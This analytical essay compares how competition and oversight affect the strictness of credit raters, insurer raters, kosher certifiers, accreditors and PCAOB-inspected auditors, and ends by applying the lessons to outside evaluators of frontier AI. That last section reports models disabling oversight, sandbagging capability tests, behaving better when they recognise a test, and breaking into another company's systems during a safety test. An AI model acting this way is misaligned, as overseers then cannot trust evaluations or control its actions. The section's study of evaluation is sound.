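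- **Rating levels.** When Fitch's share was 14 percentage points higher, firms' ratings were higher by the equivalent of one step (from A− to A, for example) for one firm in five. Comparing each firm with itself reduced this to one in nine, and the estimate became less certain. The effect was larger for firms with more debt, which have more to gain from a good rating.
- **Bond yields.** Investors demand a higher return on riskier bonds, so informative ratings should track yields. The link was about a third weaker where Fitch's share was high (31%) than where it was low (13%).
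- **Defaults.** Where Fitch's share was low, firms rated "speculative" were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as firms rated "investment grade". Where it was high, they were only 2.2 times as likely.

The comparison of defaults is the most striking. The estimates imply that default risk fell from about 2.4% to 1.0% for speculative firms and rose from about 0.3% to 0.5% for investment-grade firms. But this comparison does not adjust for the year, and risky firms may have defaulted less in the good years when Fitch was large. When Becker and Milbourn adjusted for the year, the industry and firms' accounts, ratings still lost almost two thirds of their power to predict default. When they averaged the data by industry and year, the loss was only 14%. The sample contained fewer than 200 defaults, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

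Fitch's share was unrelated to how much an industry borrowed or how profitable it was, and the bonds it rated tended to have lower ratings from the other two agencies. This counts against another explanation, that Fitch grew fastest in industries where ratings were rising anyway. The result remains disputed. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015), in *Does Increased Competition Affect Credit Ratings?*, found no relation between Fitch's share and inflated ratings once they allowed for unobserved differences between industries.

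If the effect is real, opinion shopping probably doesn't explain it. Moody's and S&P rate almost every public American company bond whether or not the issuer pays, so the issuer cannot hide a bad rating. Becker and Milbourn think that competition reduced the future profits that had made a reputation for accuracy worth protecting.

The evidence on government bonds is mixed. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* reports that from 2000 to 2016, Moody's and S&P gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share, but lower ratings after DBRS, a smaller and apparently more lenient agency, gained share.

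### Did agencies match each other's leniency?

Shopping for ratings is much easier with collateralised debt obligations (CDOs), which are pools of loans or bonds that an investment bank sells in slices. The safest slice is paid first and usually has the top rating, AAA. The bank wants this slice to be as large as possible because investors accept a low return on it. Before the law changed in 2010, a bank that disliked an agency's rating could end the contract for a small fee and keep the rating secret.

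Ratings could be inflated by opinion shopping, in which banks choose the most favorable of several honest ratings, or by catering, in which an agency relaxes its own standards to match a more lenient rival. Publishing every rating a bank requested would let investors correct for shopping but not for catering, because the agencies would already have adjusted their ratings.

Griffin, Nickerson and Tang (2013), in *Rating Shopping or Catering?*, used three tests to distinguish rating shopping from catering. The first compared CDOs rated by both Moody's and S&P with those rated by only one of them. If agencies are honest, a deal with two AAA ratings has met both agencies' standards, while a deal with one rating may have failed to meet the other agency's. Investors seem to have reasoned this way, since they demanded a return about 0.05 percentage points higher on deals with one rating. But among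 2,790 deals from 1997 to 2007, the odds of a formal default event were only about a third as high for deals with one rating as for deals with two. Only 11% of the deals had one rating, and they may have differed in other ways, so this test is not decisive.

The second test is stronger. Griffin and colleagues obtained the assumptions that both agencies had used for 716 deals. The agencies' estimates of how likely the underlying assets were to default differed by 30% on average, and their estimates of how strongly defaults would be correlated differed by 57%. Run through one model, the two sets of assumptions produced AAA slices that differed in size by about 10%. Yet among slices that both agencies rated and at least one rated AAA, 96% by value were rated AAA by both.

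S&P and Moody's used adjustments outside their models to narrow the gap between the AAA slices those models allowed. When Moody's model allowed the larger slice, S&P's adjustment made up about 70% of the difference. When S&P's model did, Moody's adjustment made up about 35%. If the agencies had made these adjustments independently, S&P's should not have depended on what Moody's model allowed.

An agency might have good reasons for these adjustments, such as information that isn't in its model. The third test therefore used the deals' later performance. Deals with larger upward adjustments were downgraded more severely, and S&P's later downgrades were more severe than Moody's on deals whose assets S&P had originally considered riskier. S&P seems to have returned to its original opinion once it no longer risked losing the business.

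Shopping still mattered, because an agency has no reason to match a rival unless the client can leave. Eric Kolchinsky, who had managed the Moody's team that rated many of these deals, told the official inquiry into the financial crisis that he could refuse only one deal. The banker on that deal brought in another agency and got the two AAA ratings he wanted.

### Why a good insurer paid for a strict rating

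Insurance companies buy ratings of their ability to pay claims. A.M. Best had almost all of this market until S&P entered in the late 1980s. S&P gave full ratings to 25 American property and liability insurers in 1992 and to more than 250 by the end of the decade. Nearly all of them already had a rating from A.M. Best, and no rule required a second.

Doherty and colleagues explain the demand with a model in which customers will pay more to a seller whose quality they know more precisely. Suppose insurers vary in financial strength from 0 to 100, and the incumbent gives its top grade to everyone above 80. Customers will treat all of them as about 90, which undervalues an insurer at 97. That insurer would pay an entrant that gives its top grade only above 95, because customers would then value it at about 97.5. It would pay nothing to an entrant whose top grade started at 70, since customers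 would learn nothing new. An insurer at 82 has no reason to buy a rating from either entrant. So the entrant does best with a stricter scale, and its clients should come from the upper end of each of the incumbent's grades.

To test this, the researchers used over 200 insurer failures to estimate every insurer's risk of insolvency in the following year from its published accounts. From 1989 to 1998, insurers that bought an S&P rating had a 56% lower average risk than those rated by A.M. Best, but the two agencies' average grades were about the same. When both agencies rated the same insurer in the same year, they agreed in 58% of cases, and S&P gave the lower grade in 38% and the higher grade in 4%.

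These figures understate S&P's strictness if insurers bought its rating only when they expected a good one. After a correction for this, S&P was stricter by 0.43 of a grade, where a single grade is as broad as "Superior" or "Excellent". The correction relies on a model of which insurers sought a second rating. In that model, insurers were more likely to buy one if they were large, were safer than the median for their A.M. Best grade, or sold mainly to businesses. Households care less than businesses about an insurer's strength because state funds protect them if it fails.

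A less flattering explanation is that S&P may have used low ratings to press insurers to pay for full ones. In 1991 it began publishing ratings that insurers had not requested, and until late 1994 it capped them at BBB. But insurers that had received an unrequested rating were not clearly more likely to buy a full one.

A.M. Best appears to have responded to S&P's entry by splitting its top grade, A+, into A++ and A+ in 1992, with a higher standard for A++. Insurers rated A++ had an average insolvency risk of 0.18%, compared with 0.27% for those rated A+. Doherty and colleagues admit that the timing doesn't prove that S&P's entry caused the split.

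### Kosher certifiers watch each other

American food companies choose and pay the agencies that certify their products as kosher, meaning that they meet Jewish dietary law. This is the same conflict of interest as in ISO certification. Lytton (2013), in *Kosher*, counts more than 300 competing private certifiers and argues that they have become reliable after a very bad start. The Forward's *Scandal and Self-Correction in Kosher Food* reports that observers in the early 1900s estimated that 40% to 65% of the meat sold as kosher in New York City was not kosher.

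At that time customers usually did not know who had supervised the food, if anyone had. Private agencies later put their own symbols on packages, and shoppers learned which to trust. About 8% of kosher consumers eat only kosher food, according to The Regulatory Review's *Could Kosher Certification Improve Food Safety and Nutritional Labeling?* (2013). These consumers often find mistakes, such as milk in the ingredients of a package labelled dairy-free, and report them to the agencies.

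Kosher certifiers also depend on each other. An agency that certifies biscuits relies on whoever certified the fat and flavourings, so another agency's carelessness can damage its own reputation. Food Safety News' *Kosher certification a model for improving private food safety audits* (2013) describes this as an incentive for agencies to oversee one another. ISO certifiers have much less reason to do so, except when they take over a rival's client.

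After a scandal at Doheny, a Los Angeles meat business, a rival certifier took over some of the other clients of Doheny's certifier. To repair its reputation, Doheny's certifier brought in auditors from the Orthodox Union, the oldest of the big kosher agencies.

This is good evidence that reputation matters to the agencies, but weaker evidence that their inspections are accurate. Shoppers can check a label, but they can't check whether a factory cleaned its tanks between products. Lytton also relies on historical and institutional evidence rather than back-checks.

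### What separates the cases

Four features seem to separate these markets. Vehicle inspection, where drivers want only a pass, is included for comparison.

| Market | With more competition | Can users tell strict from lenient? | Do clients gain from proving more than a pass? | Do rules reward all certificates alike? | Do errors come to light? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vehicle inspection | More passes | The public cannot | No | Yes | Seldom |
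| Company bonds | Higher ratings (disputed) | Some investors | Partly | Largely | Slowly |
| CDOs | Agencies matched the more lenient rival | Hardly | Not above AAA | Largely | Late, many at once |
| Insurer ratings | A stricter entrant | Brokers and business customers | Yes | No | Through insolvencies |
| Kosher food | Stronger brands | Committed shoppers | Probably | No | Often |

This is a pattern across five cases, not an estimate. I chose the features knowing how each case had turned out, and they mostly occur together, so the table cannot show which matters most. Other differences could also explain the results. For example, Doherty and colleagues point out that insurer ratings went from one agency to two, while bond ratings went from two to three.

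New competitors may be less likely to lower standards when the people who use the ratings also pay for them. Xia (2012), cited by Griffin and colleagues, found that S&P's ratings of company bonds improved when it faced competition from Egan-Jones, an agency that investors pay. Users' ability to tell strict raters from lenient ones may matter less, and does not seem to be enough to keep standards from falling. Kosher shoppers could compare symbols, while CDO investors accepted lower returns on the deals that later did worse. But bond investors relied less on ratings where Fitch had a large market share, which suggests that some noticed the decline, and ratings still rose.

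Strict entrants need clients who benefit from showing that they exceed the passing standard. Strong insurers benefited, but drivers only need to pass, and a CDO slice already rated AAA can't get a higher grade. Bond issuers are in between. Moody's and S&P already sort them into about twenty steps, so a strong firm has less to prove than an insurer in one of A.M. Best's broad grades. Fitch's ratings were on average about 0.2 steps more generous than those of Moody's and S&P.

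Regulation weakens the demand for strictness when it accepts any recognised certificate. American rules restrict some investors to investment-grade bonds, and require banks and insurers to hold more capital against bonds with lower ratings. When the regulator recognised DBRS, borrowing became cheaper for firms that DBRS had already rated. Kisgen and Strahan, whose study Doherty and colleagues describe, think investors had learned nothing new about those firms.

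Insurers can gain from a strict rating of their own financial strength, but a generous rating of the bonds and loans they own can reduce the capital they need. *Insurers and private credit* (Gilmore, 2025) reports fears, rather than measured evidence, that smaller agencies understate the risk of private loans, a growing part of insurers' investments. In contrast, *Who monitors climate risk of financial institutions?* (Basten and Kartasheva, 2025) finds that A.M. Best judged insurers' exposure to natural catastrophes more strictly than American regulators did.

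Shoppers can quickly spot errors in kosher certification by reading the package, but an agency may rate a bond ten or twenty years before it comes due. Insurance ratings are closer to kosher certification in how quickly errors show up. A.M. Best's monopoly began to erode after critics attacked it over a liability insurance crisis and several natural disasters that bankrupted insurers.

However, exposing poor ratings does not always restore standards. After the CDO ratings failed publicly, new agencies entered the market for such products. *Competition and Credit Ratings After the Fall* finds that they gave higher ratings than the old agencies, and it reports some evidence that the old agencies became more generous as the new ones gained market share.

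## Does accreditation stop certifiers from competing on leniency?

Few buyers of certified goods learn which certifiers to trust, as kosher shoppers do. Accreditation is supposed to let them trust any accredited certificate, because a specialist body has checked the certifier. In the earlier calculation of when leniency is profitable, accreditation could raise both the chance of exposure and the certifier's loss if exposed. The potential loss is large, because a certifier that loses its accreditation also loses most of the clients whose customers require it, but the chance of exposure is harder to judge.

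### What an accreditation body checks

Suppose a new certifier wants to certify small engineering firms such as the workshop that makes pump fittings. It applies to an accreditation body and pays for an assessment, which usually goes as follows:

- Assessors read the certifier's procedures for calculating audit time, choosing auditors, handling complaints and managing conflicts of interest.
- They visit the certifier's office, interview staff and read a sample of client files. The workshop's file would contain the audit-time calculation, the auditor's qualifications, his report, and evidence that the workshop had corrected any nonconformities.
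- They accompany some of the certifier's auditors to clients and watch them work, which is called a witnessed audit.
- Somebody who took no part in the assessment decides whether to accredit the certifier.

The accreditation body then repeats smaller versions of these checks, usually every year. The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008) requires accreditation bodies to restrict, suspend or withdraw the accreditation of a certifier that is no longer competent or has seriously breached its obligations.

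Reading files is a reasonable way to catch shallow audits, which leave traces on paper, and the cruder certification mills, but it is much worse at catching false passes. If the workshop's auditor saw the uncalibrated gauge and left it out of his report, his file looks the same as one for a workshop with calibrated gauges.

In a witnessed audit, the assessor sees the gauge too, but the auditor knows the assessor is watching, so he will probably record it. A witnessed audit tests whether an auditor can do the job properly, but provides little evidence of what he does on other days.

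Suppose, for illustration, that 50 of a certifier's 500 certificates are undeserved, and the accreditation body picks ten at random to check. If it re-audited those ten firms and recognised every undeserved certificate, it would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. If it only read the ten files, and one in ten undeserved certificates could be spotted from its file, the chance would be about 10%.

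The emphasis on procedures is partly deliberate. The EU regulation defines accreditation as an attestation that a body meets the requirements for a particular activity, so it covers competence rather than the accuracy of each verdict. The regulation's list of requirements for accreditation bodies has only one item on how certifiers should treat the firms they assess. Under that item, accreditation bodies must verify that certifiers do not impose unnecessary burdens and that they take account of a firm's size, sector and complexity. The list has no duty to verify that certifiers are strict enough, although the general duty to monitor competence covers some of this.

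Re-examining a certifier's verdict also has practical problems. A second audit costs about as much as the first, and the workshop may have changed in the meantime. ISO's standards are so general that a certifier could often defend a verdict the accreditation body would not have reached. Still, the IAF's guidance from the UNIDO project in Asia describes a way to re-examine verdicts.

### Who pays the accreditor, and who checks it?

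Accreditation bodies are funded largely by fees from the certifiers they assess, so they have the same kind of conflict of interest as the certifiers. The EU requires them to be not-for-profit, but this does not remove the conflict, because they still have salaries to pay.

The conflict would be serious if certifiers could choose their accreditor. National authorities in the EU must treat accreditation certificates from every national body that has passed its evaluation as equivalent, so a certifier with a choice would have little reason to pick a strict accreditor over a lenient one.

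The EU generally bars certifiers from choosing their accreditor. Each member state appoints a single national accreditation body, which may not compete with certifiers or with other states' accreditation bodies. A certifier must apply in the country where it is established unless that country has no accreditation body and has not arranged to use another's, the national body does not offer the kind of accreditation the certifier needs, or that body has not passed its evaluation for that activity. The preamble to the original EU text justifies the ban on competition by calling accreditation the last level of control and warning that competition could turn it into a commercial business.

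This removes most of the commercial reason for leniency, since a certifier that dislikes a strict assessment cannot switch to another accreditation body. Some weaker reasons remain. An accreditation body that withdraws an accreditation loses the fee, and one large certifier may provide a noticeable share of a small body's income. Exposing a bad certifier also raises the question of why the accreditation body approved it.

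Industry seems to accept the principle. Orgalime, the association of Europe's engineering industries, strongly supported the ban in *Cross border European accreditation in practice*, although it complained that the rules on cross-border accreditation were very strict. The ban has not eliminated competition entirely. The European Commission's *‘Non-national accreditation bodies’ that claim to provide accreditation* (2013) deals with private bodies in Europe that offered what they called accreditation, sometimes in direct competition with the national accreditation bodies.

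The EU may soon revise the regulation. *EA position on the revision of Regulation 765* (2025), from European Accreditation, urged the Commission to keep one accreditation body per country and not to introduce competition. European Accreditation's members hold these monopolies, so its position is unsurprising, but that does not affect the merits of the argument for the ban. Britain's version of the law, in *Chapter II Accreditation*, still forbids the national body to compete with certifiers but no longer contains the clause on competition between accreditation bodies.

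Outside Europe, certifiers often have more choice of accreditation body. The United States has several, and a certifier can also seek accreditation from a foreign one. The main safeguard is peer evaluation, in which accreditation bodies assess one another against ISO/IEC 17011, the international standard for their work. Those that pass can join an arrangement under which each accepts the others' accreditations.

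The IAF ran this arrangement for certifiers, and the International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) ran one for laboratories and inspection bodies. Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026) has replaced both organisations and runs a single arrangement. Regional groups still organise much of the peer evaluation, so the merger simplifies the system without adding a new check on verdicts.

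The obvious weakness of peer evaluation is that the evaluators will later be evaluated themselves. EU law adds some outside pressure by requiring states to monitor their accreditation bodies and by having the results published, but outsiders may not take part in individual evaluations. The differences between accreditation bodies in the UNIDO study may mean that peer evaluation does not make them equally strict.

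The obvious test of accreditation would compare accredited and unaccredited ISO certifiers that audit similar firms, but none of the ISO studies discussed so far does this. The comparison would also have to account for selection, because a firm that wants only the certificate is more likely to buy an unaccredited one, and its management system would probably be worse whoever audited it. American financial auditing provides much better evidence on how oversight affects assessors.

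### What happened when inspectors began to check American auditors

Until 2003, American audit firms reviewed one another. The profession paid for these peer reviews, and even the largest firms had one only every three years. Critics complained that the reviewers lacked independence and that enforcement was weak. The Sarbanes–Oxley Act then created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to oversee auditors.

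The PCAOB answers to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the American market regulator. Most of its money comes from a levy on public companies and broker-dealers, according to CFO Dive, so its inspectors do not depend on fees from the firms they inspect. They make annual visits to firms with more than 100 listed clients and visit smaller ones at least every three years.

PCAOB inspectors select individual audits and assess whether the firm gathered enough evidence to support its opinion. This goes well beyond checking procedures but is less than a back-check, because inspectors examine the auditor's work and do not recount the company's stock. If the evidence was too thin, the firm has to do more work on that audit and change how it does later ones. The PCAOB also reviews the firm's quality control, and publishes its criticisms only if the firm fails to address them within 12 months.

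Gipper, Leuz and Maffett (2019), in *Public Oversight and Reporting Credibility*, tested whether this made investors trust company accounts more. When a company announces profits above or below analysts' forecasts, its share price should move more if investors believe the figures. For example, if a surprise of the same size used to move the price by 2% and now moves it by 2.4%, the response has grown by a fifth.

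Inspections began at different times for different auditors, which allowed two comparisons. The first compared clients of the large American audit firms with foreign companies listed in the United States whose auditors the PCAOB was not yet inspecting. The large American firms had limited inspections in 2003 and full ones in 2004. The response to their clients' earnings news rose by almost 20% relative to the foreign companies. It became significantly stronger once the PCAOB had published its first reports, and grew further after the full inspections.

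The second comparison is cleaner. The PCAOB spread its first inspections of small American firms over three years, so the researchers could compare clients whose auditors had been inspected with clients whose auditors were still waiting. The response also rose in this comparison. Very few of these inspections coincided with other parts of the Sarbanes–Oxley Act taking effect, which is the main alternative explanation for the results at large firms.

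The study has two important limits. It measures what investors believed, and they could have been wrong. It also cannot separate inspections from penalties or new auditing standards, because all of them arrived together. (Gipper had been a research fellow at the PCAOB and Leuz an adviser to it, although the board did not fund the study.)

Some governments refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux 2016) compared auditors of foreign companies listed in the United States that the PCAOB could inspect with those it could not. Auditors open to inspection issued more going-concern warnings and reported more material weaknesses in clients' internal controls, and their clients manipulated earnings less. The two groups had not differed observably before inspections began, and the effect appeared whether or not the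 country had its own audit regulator.

The increase in warnings could mean that auditors had become less lenient, or that they had become too cautious, since an inspector is more likely to criticise a missing warning than an unnecessary one. The drop in earnings manipulation makes the second explanation less likely, because excess caution about warnings would not change how clients report profits.

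Fung, Raman and Zhu (2017), in *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality for non-US-listed foreign clients?*, found a wider effect among companies from 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but whose auditors were registered with the PCAOB because of other clients. Audits of these companies improved after the auditor's first inspection, by more than they had under the threat of inspection alone. The PCAOB had no interest in these audits, so the inspected firms seem to have changed how they worked in general. Gipper and colleagues report that Krishnan, Krishnan and Song found that the accounts of an inspected firm's American-listed clients became more informative relative to those of its other clients. The two findings are compatible if all clients benefited and the listed ones benefited most.

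### Did the bad auditors leave?

Oversight can also work by driving out low-quality assessors. DeFond and Lennox (2011), in *The effect of SOX on small auditor exits and audit quality*, found that more than 600 auditors with fewer than 100 listed clients left the market after the Sarbanes–Oxley Act. Those that left were of lower quality than those that stayed, judging by their avoidance of peer reviews, their breaches of PCAOB rules, and the severity of their review and inspection reports. Their former clients were more likely to receive going-concern warnings from the next auditor.

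This result is less secure than the evidence on inspections. A small firm that has decided to give up its listed clients has no reason to comply with the PCAOB's rules, so breaking them may show that the firm was leaving rather than that its audits were bad. The extra warnings may also partly reflect the change of auditor, since Lennox had earlier found that new auditors were harsher than existing ones towards companies with clean records.

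In their reply, *Further Evidence on the Effect of Regulation on the Exit of Small Auditors*, Fargher, Jiang and Yu measured audit quality by clients' discretionary accruals and by how likely clients were to restate their accounts. They did not find that the departing auditors were worse than the small firms that replaced them. Both measures depend on the client as well as the auditor, so they may miss real differences. Still, whether the auditors that left were the weak ones remains disputed.

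The inspection reports do not seem to have helped companies choose better auditors either. Lennox and Pittman (2010) found that audit clients did not regard them as a useful signal of quality. The reports do not name the companies whose audits were deficient, and they omit any criticism of quality control that the audit firm corrects in time. If the PCAOB improved audits, it probably did so by pressuring audit firms directly rather than by moving business to the strict ones.

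### The American board in 2026

The PCAOB has recently become weaker. The SEC cut the PCAOB's 2026 budget by 9.4%, to $362 million, and reduced the board chair's pay by 52%. The budget falls again in 2027, to $350 million (Umesh 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The SEC has also replaced all but one of the board's members.

The PCAOB's latest inspection findings are hard to interpret. George Kramer, who worked in its legal office for 12 years, examined the Big Four's results in *Are the Big Four Auditors’ PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?* (2026). Inspectors found seriously deficient evidence in 26% of the Big Four audits they examined in 2022 and 2023, 20% in 2024 and only 8% in 2025. At Ernst & Young the rate fell from 37% to 28% and then to 5%. The Big Four's overall drop from 2024 to 2025 is far too large to be chance. Extending the earlier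 trend would have given a rate of 14% to 17% for 2025.

Kramer suspects that the board, or possibly the SEC, removed findings that the inspectors had proposed. He points out that the four reports are dated from 21 May to 22 July, whereas the previous year's were all dated the same day. He also notes that the PCAOB didn't explain the improvement, although a year earlier it had published a staff study of a smaller one. He admits that this is speculation about a confidential process, and the improvement could still be genuine.

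As with pass rates, fewer deficiencies could mean better audits or more lenient inspectors, and nobody outside the PCAOB can tell which without re-examining the same audits.

The method of inspection is changing too. The PCAOB's chair, Demetrios Logothetis, wants inspectors to spend less time on individual audits and more on firms' systems of quality control, as Vien reports in *PCAOB approves modernized inspections*. That shift would bring the PCAOB closer to what accreditation bodies do. Better systems could improve many audits at once, but inspectors would be less able to see whether the systems produce sound verdicts. In June the PCAOB also proposed dropping a requirement that the largest firms hire an outside expert to evaluate their quality control, according to Law360's *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*.

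Auditors still face penalties for outright misconduct. In August 2026 the SEC set up a new enforcement unit for accounting and auditing. Bracewell's *The SEC's Mixed Message* (2026) predicts that the unit will concentrate on repeated and egregious violations. That focus would deter fraud more than it would deter auditors from giving clients the benefit of the doubt.

### Failures among approved assessors

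Even in its stronger years, the American system missed a large certification mill. In May 2024 the SEC charged BF Borgers, a Colorado audit firm registered with the PCAOB, with what it called a "massive fraud". The SEC found that staff had copied the previous year's working papers, changed the dates and passed them off as new audits. The firm's work went into more than 1,500 filings. BF Borgers and its owner agreed to a $14 million payment and a permanent ban from auditing listed companies. Perkins Coie's *Audit Firm Settles SEC Fraud Charges and Agrees to Permanent Suspension* (2024) called the circumstances egregious and unlikely to recur elsewhere.

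Registration did not guarantee an honest audit, and the fraud had gone on for more than two years, but the eventual sanction was total. The case is weak evidence on leniency competition because the charges concerned fabricated work, not favours to particular clients. It does show that inspectors who rely on an auditor's files need to consider that the files may be false.

A carbon credit is a tradable claim that a project has cut or avoided a tonne of carbon dioxide. The main schemes issue credits only after an approved verifier, usually an accredited one, has checked the project. The project's developer generally chooses and pays the verifier. Researchers have found that many credits, especially from forest protection, represented much smaller cuts than their sellers claimed. Cynthia Giles, a former head of enforcement at the US Environmental Protection Agency, and Cary Coglianese, a law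 professor, argued in 2025 that auditors cannot make these credits reliable.

Their conclusion seems right, but the conflict of interest may not be the whole reason. The size of a cut depends on what would have happened without the project, which nobody can observe. If a scheme's rules allow a generous estimate, a verifier who approves it has applied them correctly, as the auditor of Jensen Farms may have done. Stricter accreditation would not help in that case. Even a back-check would have no true value to compare with the verifier's figure.

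The Grenfell Tower Inquiry made a more direct finding about leniency. Its final report, published in September 2024, examined the June 2017 fire that killed 72 people in the London tower block. It found that makers of the cladding and insulation had deliberately misled the market, but it also criticised the bodies that certified their products. One was the British Board of Agrément (BBA), which had certified the cladding panel. The panel's maker, Arconic, had withheld the results of fire tests in which one form of the panel did badly.

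The inquiry concluded that the manufacturers' dishonesty succeeded largely because the BBA was incompetent, did not stick to its own checks and was too willing to accommodate its customers. It thought the BBA had failed to manage the conflict between winning or keeping customers and being rigorous for the people who relied on its certificates. This is close to saying that the BBA traded leniency for business, and the inquiry had the power to compel evidence. But the inquiry judged only one certifier, and its findings do not show that the BBA would have been stricter with fewer rivals.

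The inquiry also found that UKAS, which had accredited the BBA, did not assess organisations rigorously or comprehensively enough and relied too much on their candour. A certifier that has trusted its clients too much is unlikely to volunteer this to its accreditor.

### Which part of oversight seems to work?

Entry rules look weakest when used alone. Licensed garages in New York and accredited inspection firms in Sweden still passed more cars when they had more rivals, and Gujarat's certified audit teams reported false readings. Entry rules may keep out some of the worst assessors, if DeFond and Lennox are right, but they do little to change the incentives of those who get in.

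Procedure checks are harder to assess because nobody has tested them separately from other kinds of oversight. They should work better against shallow audits than against false passes, which is useful in ISO certification, where certifiers competing on price are most likely to cut audit days. But the IAF's rules on audit time leave certifiers so much discretion that an accreditation body may find a short audit and still have no grounds to object.

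The evidence is strongest for re-examining actual verdicts. In Gujarat, this was part of a package that eliminated most false reports. At the PCAOB, it came with penalties and new standards, and the results of Lamoreaux and of Gipper and colleagues cannot separate the effects of the three. Fung and colleagues found that auditors who already faced the threat of inspection improved further once inspectors had come. This is some evidence that the examination itself matters, perhaps because it teaches auditors what they have been getting wrong.

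Sanctions probably matter mainly in combination with re-examination. New York's licence suspensions did not stop stations from being more lenient where they had more rivals. Heavier penalties would have given stations more to lose if caught, but most improper passes would presumably still have gone unnoticed. Re-examination also needs sanctions, because an assessor who expects no consequences has little reason to mind being caught.

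Re-examiners also need to be independent of the people they examine, as the PCAOB's inspectors and Gujarat's back-checkers were. ISO accreditation includes many procedure checks and a severe sanction, withdrawal. Its main gap is that accreditation bodies seldom have to check for themselves whether a certified firm deserves its certificate.

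## Who tests frontier AI models today, and who chooses and pays them?

Accreditation bodies oversee ISO certifiers, though imperfectly. No such body has overseen the organisations that test frontier AI models (the most capable general-purpose models). Most of these organisations can test an unreleased model only because its developer has agreed to give them access.

### What outside evaluators look for

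Most evaluators test the model itself. They measure dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone break into a computer network or make a biological weapon. They test its safeguards, the training and filters that should make it refuse such requests. They also look for misaligned behaviour, the pursuit of goals its developer did not intend. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), a policy post by an evaluator that specialises in deception, mentions models that disabled oversight mechanisms or deliberately did badly on capability tests.

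An evaluator can also check whether a company follows its own safety framework, the document that describes how it manages these risks. A California law in force since 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish such a framework and comply with it. Few outsiders do this kind of check yet. It is much like an ISO audit, because it covers the company's routines as well as its products.

### Who lets the testers in

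Governments run some of the testers, including the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Both are publicly funded, so neither needs developers' fees. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that their tests have found safety problems that developers fixed before release. Among private testers, METR is a non-profit, while firms such as Irregular and EquiStamp test models commercially. Apollo Research reports working with all the frontier developers on pre-release tests.

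Developers largely decide which outsiders get access to their models. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, published in July 2026, describes a system that rests on companies voluntarily working with outsiders. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that "you have to stay on their good side". Rif Saurous of METR told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were under "soft pressure" to keep up good relationships so that developers would want to go on working with them, according to CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*.

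Both men know the work firsthand, and Saurous had little to gain by admitting this about his own employer. But they described a pressure, and neither gave an example of a tester who had softened a finding.

Outsiders can learn little about how testers are paid. Brundage and colleagues report that developers usually grant access to non-public information through one-off contracts whose terms are rarely public. Even a non-profit that charges nothing can depend on a developer, because it would lose much of its purpose without access to unreleased models.

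Developers also have considerable control over what the public learns. They summarise many outside tests in system cards, the documents they publish about new models, and some evaluators also publish their own reports. But Brundage and colleagues find that when a test involves non-public information, developers can substantially influence its timing, its scope and whether the results appear. Readers can rarely tell from the published material whether someone softened or withheld a bad result. The pump manufacturer is in a similar position when it sees its supplier's certificate but not the audit report.

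### Days instead of weeks

Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time with models before release, in some cases days instead of weeks. They often have to share a single connection to the model with other testers, which limits how many requests they can send. The Axios report relies on a handful of interviews, but *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) documents a case in which Apollo Research and the UK AISI each had less than a week to test Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. By contrast, some outside assessments have lasted more than 20 business days.

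Short tests often miss rare behaviour. If a model does something dangerous in one run out of a thousand, a tester with time for 300 runs has about a 26% chance of seeing it, while one with time for 3,000 has about a 95% chance. Here the client, rather than the auditor, makes the audit shallow by limiting the sample size.

Harder tests also cost more. Chris Canal, who runs EquiStamp, told Axios that a tougher version of one cybersecurity test would need unpublished software vulnerabilities, which sell for $50,000 to $100,000 each. Ten would cost at least $500,000 before any testing began. When he raised this with one frontier developer, the company suggested that its model could look for new vulnerabilities on the open internet.

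Time is only part of it, because testers also differ in how much of the model they can see. Charnock and colleagues distinguish three levels:

- **Black-box:** the tester can send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes with the reasoning it writes out before answering.
- **Grey-box:** the tester also sees some of the internals, such as the probabilities the model gives to possible next words.
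- **White-box:** the tester can examine all the internal calculations and retrain the model to see what it is capable of.

Outside evaluators often get only black-box access, which is a growing problem because models increasingly recognise tests and behave better in them. In a joint project with OpenAI, Apollo Research edited the written reasoning of OpenAI's o3 model. When Apollo deleted passages in which the model reasoned that it might be in a test, the rate of covert actions rose from 13.2% to 24.2%. When Apollo inserted such passages, the rate fell from 24.5% to 18.6%. Testers with ordinary black-box access cannot run this experiment because they cannot edit the model's reasoning.

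Reading the model's reasoning isn't enough either, since a model may recognise a test without writing that down. Anthropic examined the internal workings of its Mythos Preview model and found signs of unwritten test awareness at a rate of 6.5%, compared with 0.8% for written awareness. Apollo Research therefore wants outside testers to have the same access as a company's own testers. Apollo would benefit commercially or scientifically from such a rule, but the Mythos Preview figures come from the developer, which had no obvious reason to exaggerate them.

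An honest evaluator with black-box access could pass a model that a better-equipped evaluator would fail, without anyone being lenient in the ordinary sense.

Developers have legitimate reasons to limit access as well. Charnock and colleagues acknowledge that a tester who can retrain a model or examine its filters learns how to get around its protections, and that someone who tests several companies' models might pass one company's secrets to another. Supervising outsiders also takes staff time. They think safeguards used in other industries, such as temporary accounts and document rooms on the company's premises, would solve most of these problems. That seems likely for access to documents, but they concede that some newer technical safeguards are not yet efficient enough for large-scale use.

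### Evaluators inside the company

A test just before release can come too late. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a safety test. According to Axios, Marius Hobbhahn, chief executive of Apollo Research, argued that a capable misaligned model will already do harm during training or internal tests, so release is no longer the important barrier.

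In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed his company to stationing evaluators inside it, and Sam Altman pledged that OpenAI would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator would see far more than one who has a few days with a finished model. But under a voluntary pledge the company can presumably still pick the evaluator and end the arrangement, and an evaluator who works in its offices every day may grow close to the company's staff faster than a visiting auditor would.

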